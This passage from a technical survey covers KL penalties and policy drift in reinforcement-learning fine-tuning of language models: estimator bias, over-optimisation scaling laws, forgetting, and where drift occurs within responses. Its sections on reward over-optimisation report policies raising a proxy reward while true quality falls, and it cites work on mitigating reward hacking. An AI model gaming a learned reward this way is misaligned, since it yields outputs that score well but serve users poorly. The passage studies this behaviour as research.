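A mismatch of 0.001 nats per token lowers the estimate by 10 nats over a response of 10,000 tokens, and the estimate can even be negative. k1 in the loss is also no longer harmless noise, because its average gradient becomes −∇KL(μ‖π), so each step moves the policy away from the one that generated the data. Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward were more unstable with older samples.

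The standard correction multiplies each token's term by w = π/μ. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO's KL term lacks this weight and proposes w · k3 instead. Differentiating the product also corrects the direction of the penalty. When μ = π, the resulting gradient is the sum of the gradients from k3 in the loss and k3 in the reward. In the table above, this sum is 0.400 + 0.149 = 0.549, which is the correct value.

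This works only if the software also differentiates w. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes a version that treats w as a constant. That version corrects for the source of the samples, but its k3 term still penalises the forward KL. The paper adds that many earlier methods worked well without any correction.

Per-token weights still do not give the right gradient for a whole response. The right gradient requires the product of the weights over all tokens, and Shah and colleagues note that this product varies enormously for long responses. A common compromise is truncated importance sampling, which caps the weights. Capping reduces the variance but makes the estimate biased again. Lambert's textbook includes this method among its implementation techniques.

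A KL penalty can be useful even when its gradient is biased. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, using samples up to 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, but adding the k1 estimator to the reward or the k3 estimator to the loss stabilised it, even with β at only 0.005.

### What open projects use

Published systems differ in which penalty they apply. Lambert presents a penalty in the reward as the reference form for RLHF, and OpenAI's InstructGPT put k1 in the reward. DeepSeekMath introduced GRPO with k3 in the loss. DeepSeek-R1 kept this choice, and many later projects copied it. According to Shah and colleagues, the training system DAPO uses no KL penalty, and the developers of the Prime-RL library appear to have removed theirs.

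In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Norwegian model with the exact per-token KL in the loss, and report that the extra computation was negligible. Their samples were always three updates old, and they applied no importance weights.

Training libraries often support several of these options. For example, verl lets users put k1 in the reward, and has an option that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) passes on a recommendation to use k2 because k3's gradient is biased. The recommendation is sound for a penalty in the loss, but by the calculation above, k2 in the reward would have the wrong gradient.

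Calculating a limit on drift therefore requires the published β, the estimator, where it is applied, any normalisation of the reward and the age of the samples. Without all of this information, one has to measure the drift itself.

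## Drift measured in trained language models

The best-known measurements of drift come from studies of over-optimisation, where training keeps raising a learned reward after response quality has begun to fall. More recent studies have compared drift with forgetting and examined where in a response it occurs.

### Reward against drift

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the language model's gold score. They measured drift as KL(π‖π_ref) over whole responses, in nats.

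As drift grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted for each method and proxy. The best-of-n formula came from data up to 6 nats and then correctly predicted results up to 10 nats. According to these formulas, the gain returns to zero at four times the drift of the peak for best-of-n, and at e² ≈ 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

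Reinforcement learning drifted much further than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. No policy can reach a given average reward with less drift than π*, so the difference in drift between the two methods is a lower limit on the reinforcement learning policy's KL from π*. The difference also means that equal drift does not imply equal optimisation pressure when the methods differ.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty, so R/β did not limit their drift, which grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty, the policy had a higher proxy score at the same drift, as the theory predicts, but not a higher gold score. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

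Later work extended the curves to other methods and to the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and prove that

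gain in true reward ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the drift, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Even with p = 1, the data can support at most 7.1 nats of useful drift for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. These figures are not literal limits for real reward models, because under the independence assumption a comparison gives no information about any other response.

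Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model for the gold scores and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gain from best-of-n grew in proportion to √(ln M), with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for √(ln M)). Reweighting sampled responses by exp(r/β), which approximates π*, gave the same pattern. But with 8,192 samples per prompt, neither method can drift by more than 9 nats. The experiments also did not include any policies trained by reinforcement learning.

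### Drift and forgetting

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studied how much a model forgets when it learns something new. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers. Others used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning left scores on older benchmarks nearly unchanged, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning lost old skills as they improved on the new task.

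Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), measured on prompts from the new task. For the language models, its R² was 0.71. The often-quoted R² of 0.96 is from a small image classifier that forgot how to recognise clothing as it learned to tell even digits from odd ones. They chose this task because they could train the network to convergence many times. On the same task, the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), had an R² of 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached at most 0.58.

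The drift bounds do not explain the relationship between drift on a new task and the loss of old skills, because they do not cover prompts outside the training distribution. Any such link must therefore come from how networks share weights between tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no explanation for the mechanism.

The experiments suggest that reinforcement learning drifts less because it trains on the model's own current samples. On the chemistry questions, the two methods that trained on such samples reached the same accuracy with less drift than the two that used fixed data, whether or not the method also learned from wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning can do as well with the right data. In the digit task, training on the correct labels closest in KL to the original network caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

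They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(π‖π_ref). If the network can represent any policy, that policy is the reference restricted to correct answers, which is also the limit of π* as β goes to zero. In the proof, they treat training as repeatedly keeping the correct samples and refitting the policy to them.

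On-policy training favours low drift, but ordinary gradient steps do not necessarily minimise it. In the earlier example with five responses, the three correct ones have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. If the policy has one adjustable logit per response, the gradient of the average reward moves each logit in proportion to the response's current probability, so common correct answers gain on rarer ones. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the most common correct answer has probability 0.78, compared with 0.44 under the policy that reaches the same accuracy with the least drift. The drift is 0.91 nats, when 0.64 would have been enough.

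### A weaker correlation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but drift predicted forgetting less well in their experiments. They trained models to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions and solve arithmetic puzzles. Self-SFT imitates correct answers from the original model, while SFT imitates a 70-billion-parameter model. GRPO had a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Each cell gives the forward KL on the target task, followed by the average drop in accuracy on other tasks in percentage points. They do not state the unit of KL, which is presumably nats per response.

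| Model and target task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

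Across all 18 cases, the correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52. Part of the disagreement with Shenfeld and colleagues probably comes from pooling the tasks, because KL is far larger on the arithmetic puzzles than on the other two. Within a single target task, the correlation is 0.75 for instructions, 0.90 for knowledge and 0.90 for arithmetic, though each is based on only six models. Shenfeld and colleagues obtained their highest figure from many runs on one task, and they fitted a curve instead of a straight line.

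Even within each task, much of the correlation comes from GRPO having both low KL and little forgetting, and the order of the two supervised methods is inconsistent. One model lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0, while another gained slightly at a KL of 70.6. A fixed KL threshold would therefore be a poor test for forgetting across tasks.

For π*, the forward and reverse KL add up to at most R/β, which is 20 here. If the GRPO figures are in nats per response, both GRPO models trained on arithmetic exceed this limit on the forward KL alone, so they must be far from π*. There was little reason to expect the limit to hold, because GRPO normalises the reward and usually applies the penalty token by token.

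Chen and colleagues tested the penalty's contribution by setting β to zero. The trade-off between new and old skills stayed about the same, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model generated fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data. In these experiments, on-policy data reduced forgetting more than the penalty did. However, in a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, the on-policy objective also caused forgetting once the new behaviour was far from anything the policy already did.

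Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning produced a lower KL divergence from the original model. It also raised the average score on tasks that need little reasoning from 45.7 to 53.2, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 21.1.

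*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured what models forget when supervised fine-tuning teaches them new facts from documents. The models generally lost the most ability in mathematics, programming and following instructions. Synthetic news articles generally caused more forgetting than biomedical documents. The paper attributes this difference to the news being further from what the models already knew.

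Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.1 reduced these losses in some cases but not in others. After training on the news articles, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics score fell from 37.2 to 36.2 with the penalty and to 23.9 without it. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's instruction-following score fell further with the penalty (from 85.3 to 64.9) than without it (to 68.1).

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines changes inside the network that KL does not measure. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind old skills than supervised fine-tuning but learned the new task more slowly.

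### Where drift occurs within a response

The KL divergence over a whole response could come from small changes at every token or large changes at a few. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained model wrote solutions to competition problems, and the paper compared its next-token probabilities at every position with those of the model before that training.

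The measure was the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from the midpoint of the two and never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. It was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for a model trained with SimpleRL, a version of GRPO, and still at more than 83% for a model trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. Divergence was highest on average at the start of a response and rose slightly again at the end, but individual responses also had large changes in the middle. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

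The few changed positions accounted for the gain in ability. The original model solved about 8% of the 2024 AIME problems. When about 38 tokens per response (4%) came from the SimpleRL model instead, accuracy rose to 25%, the same as the SimpleRL model's own. Matching the DAPO model's accuracy of about 44% took roughly 280 tokens (8%) from that model. Conversely, when 29 tokens in the SimpleRL model's responses came from the original model, accuracy fell back to 8%.

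Sparse changes can still add up to a large drift. KL(π‖π_ref) is at least twice the JS divergence, so a position with a JS divergence of 0.1 contributes at least 0.2 nats, and 50 such positions contribute at least 10. Raising average accuracy from 8% to 45% requires at least about 0.5 nats of drift. The DAPO model probably drifted far more than that minimum, given how many tokens it took to reproduce its accuracy.

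Most of the trained models' new top tokens were already plausible under the original model. At positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the DAPO model's top token was among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time. Only about 5% of these top tokens had a probability below 0.01 under the original model, and almost none did for SimpleRL. But a response made of plausible tokens can still be very unlikely under the original model, because changes in token probability multiply. If 38 tokens in a response each become three times as likely and nothing else changes, the whole response becomes about 10¹⁸ times as likely.

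### Training without a penalty

*DAPO* (2025) drops the KL penalty as unnecessary because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway. Whole-response KL figures for reasoning models trained without the penalty are scarce, so one cannot compare their drift directly with the bounds for a given β.

Even without a KL penalty, other features of training slow drift. Training starts at the reference and usually stops before convergence, so Nicolicioiu and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that policies trained this way stay close to the reference. On-policy sampling also helps, because only responses that the model samples can be rewarded.

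Common algorithms also limit the size of each update. PPO, which Gao and colleagues used, discourages large departures from a recent version of the policy. They report that this made drift from the original model grow much more slowly and led to less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

Meng and colleagues tested step size separately from the penalty. DAPO normally stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once that probability exceeds 1.28 times its value under the policy that generated the samples. In a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering this threshold to 1.2 reduced the number of changed positions but made the largest changes larger. Such limits slow drift but don't cap the total. At a factor of 1.2 per update, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.9 in about 25 updates.

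*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, and that β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. It suggests that the problem may be specific to this kind of task. For a reward between 0 and 1, the theoretical limit on drift at this β is R/β = 10,000 nats, which is too loose to explain why the penalty helped.

Other projects keep the KL penalty but change the reference model during training. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the KL term came to dominate the loss during long training runs, and progress slowed. *Scaling Up RL* therefore replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy from time to time. Each replacement also resets the limit on drift, which is then measured from the new reference.

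In theory, resetting the reference for round i has the same optimum as keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty strength to β/i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two in RLHF. Lowering β worked better than keeping it fixed, but resetting the reference worked best. The difference must therefore come from the path that training takes. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near the region where the reward model proved reliable in the previous round, whereas a weaker penalty towards the original reference does not.

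A model penalised for diverging from a recent reference can still lose behaviours. *ARMOR* (2026) used the best model so far as the reference, because a penalty towards the original model made performance deteriorate quickly. It tracked both directions of KL and found that penalising the reverse KL was not enough to keep training stable and improving. A model could come to rely on a few shortcuts that the reference already used, and this would raise the reverse KL only slightly.

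In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) looked for the same kind of loss in reasoning models by checking which questions each model could answer correctly within a fixed number of attempts. After reinforcement learning, the questions the models could no longer answer outnumbered those they could newly answer. Some models became less predictable from token to token, but their final answers became less varied.
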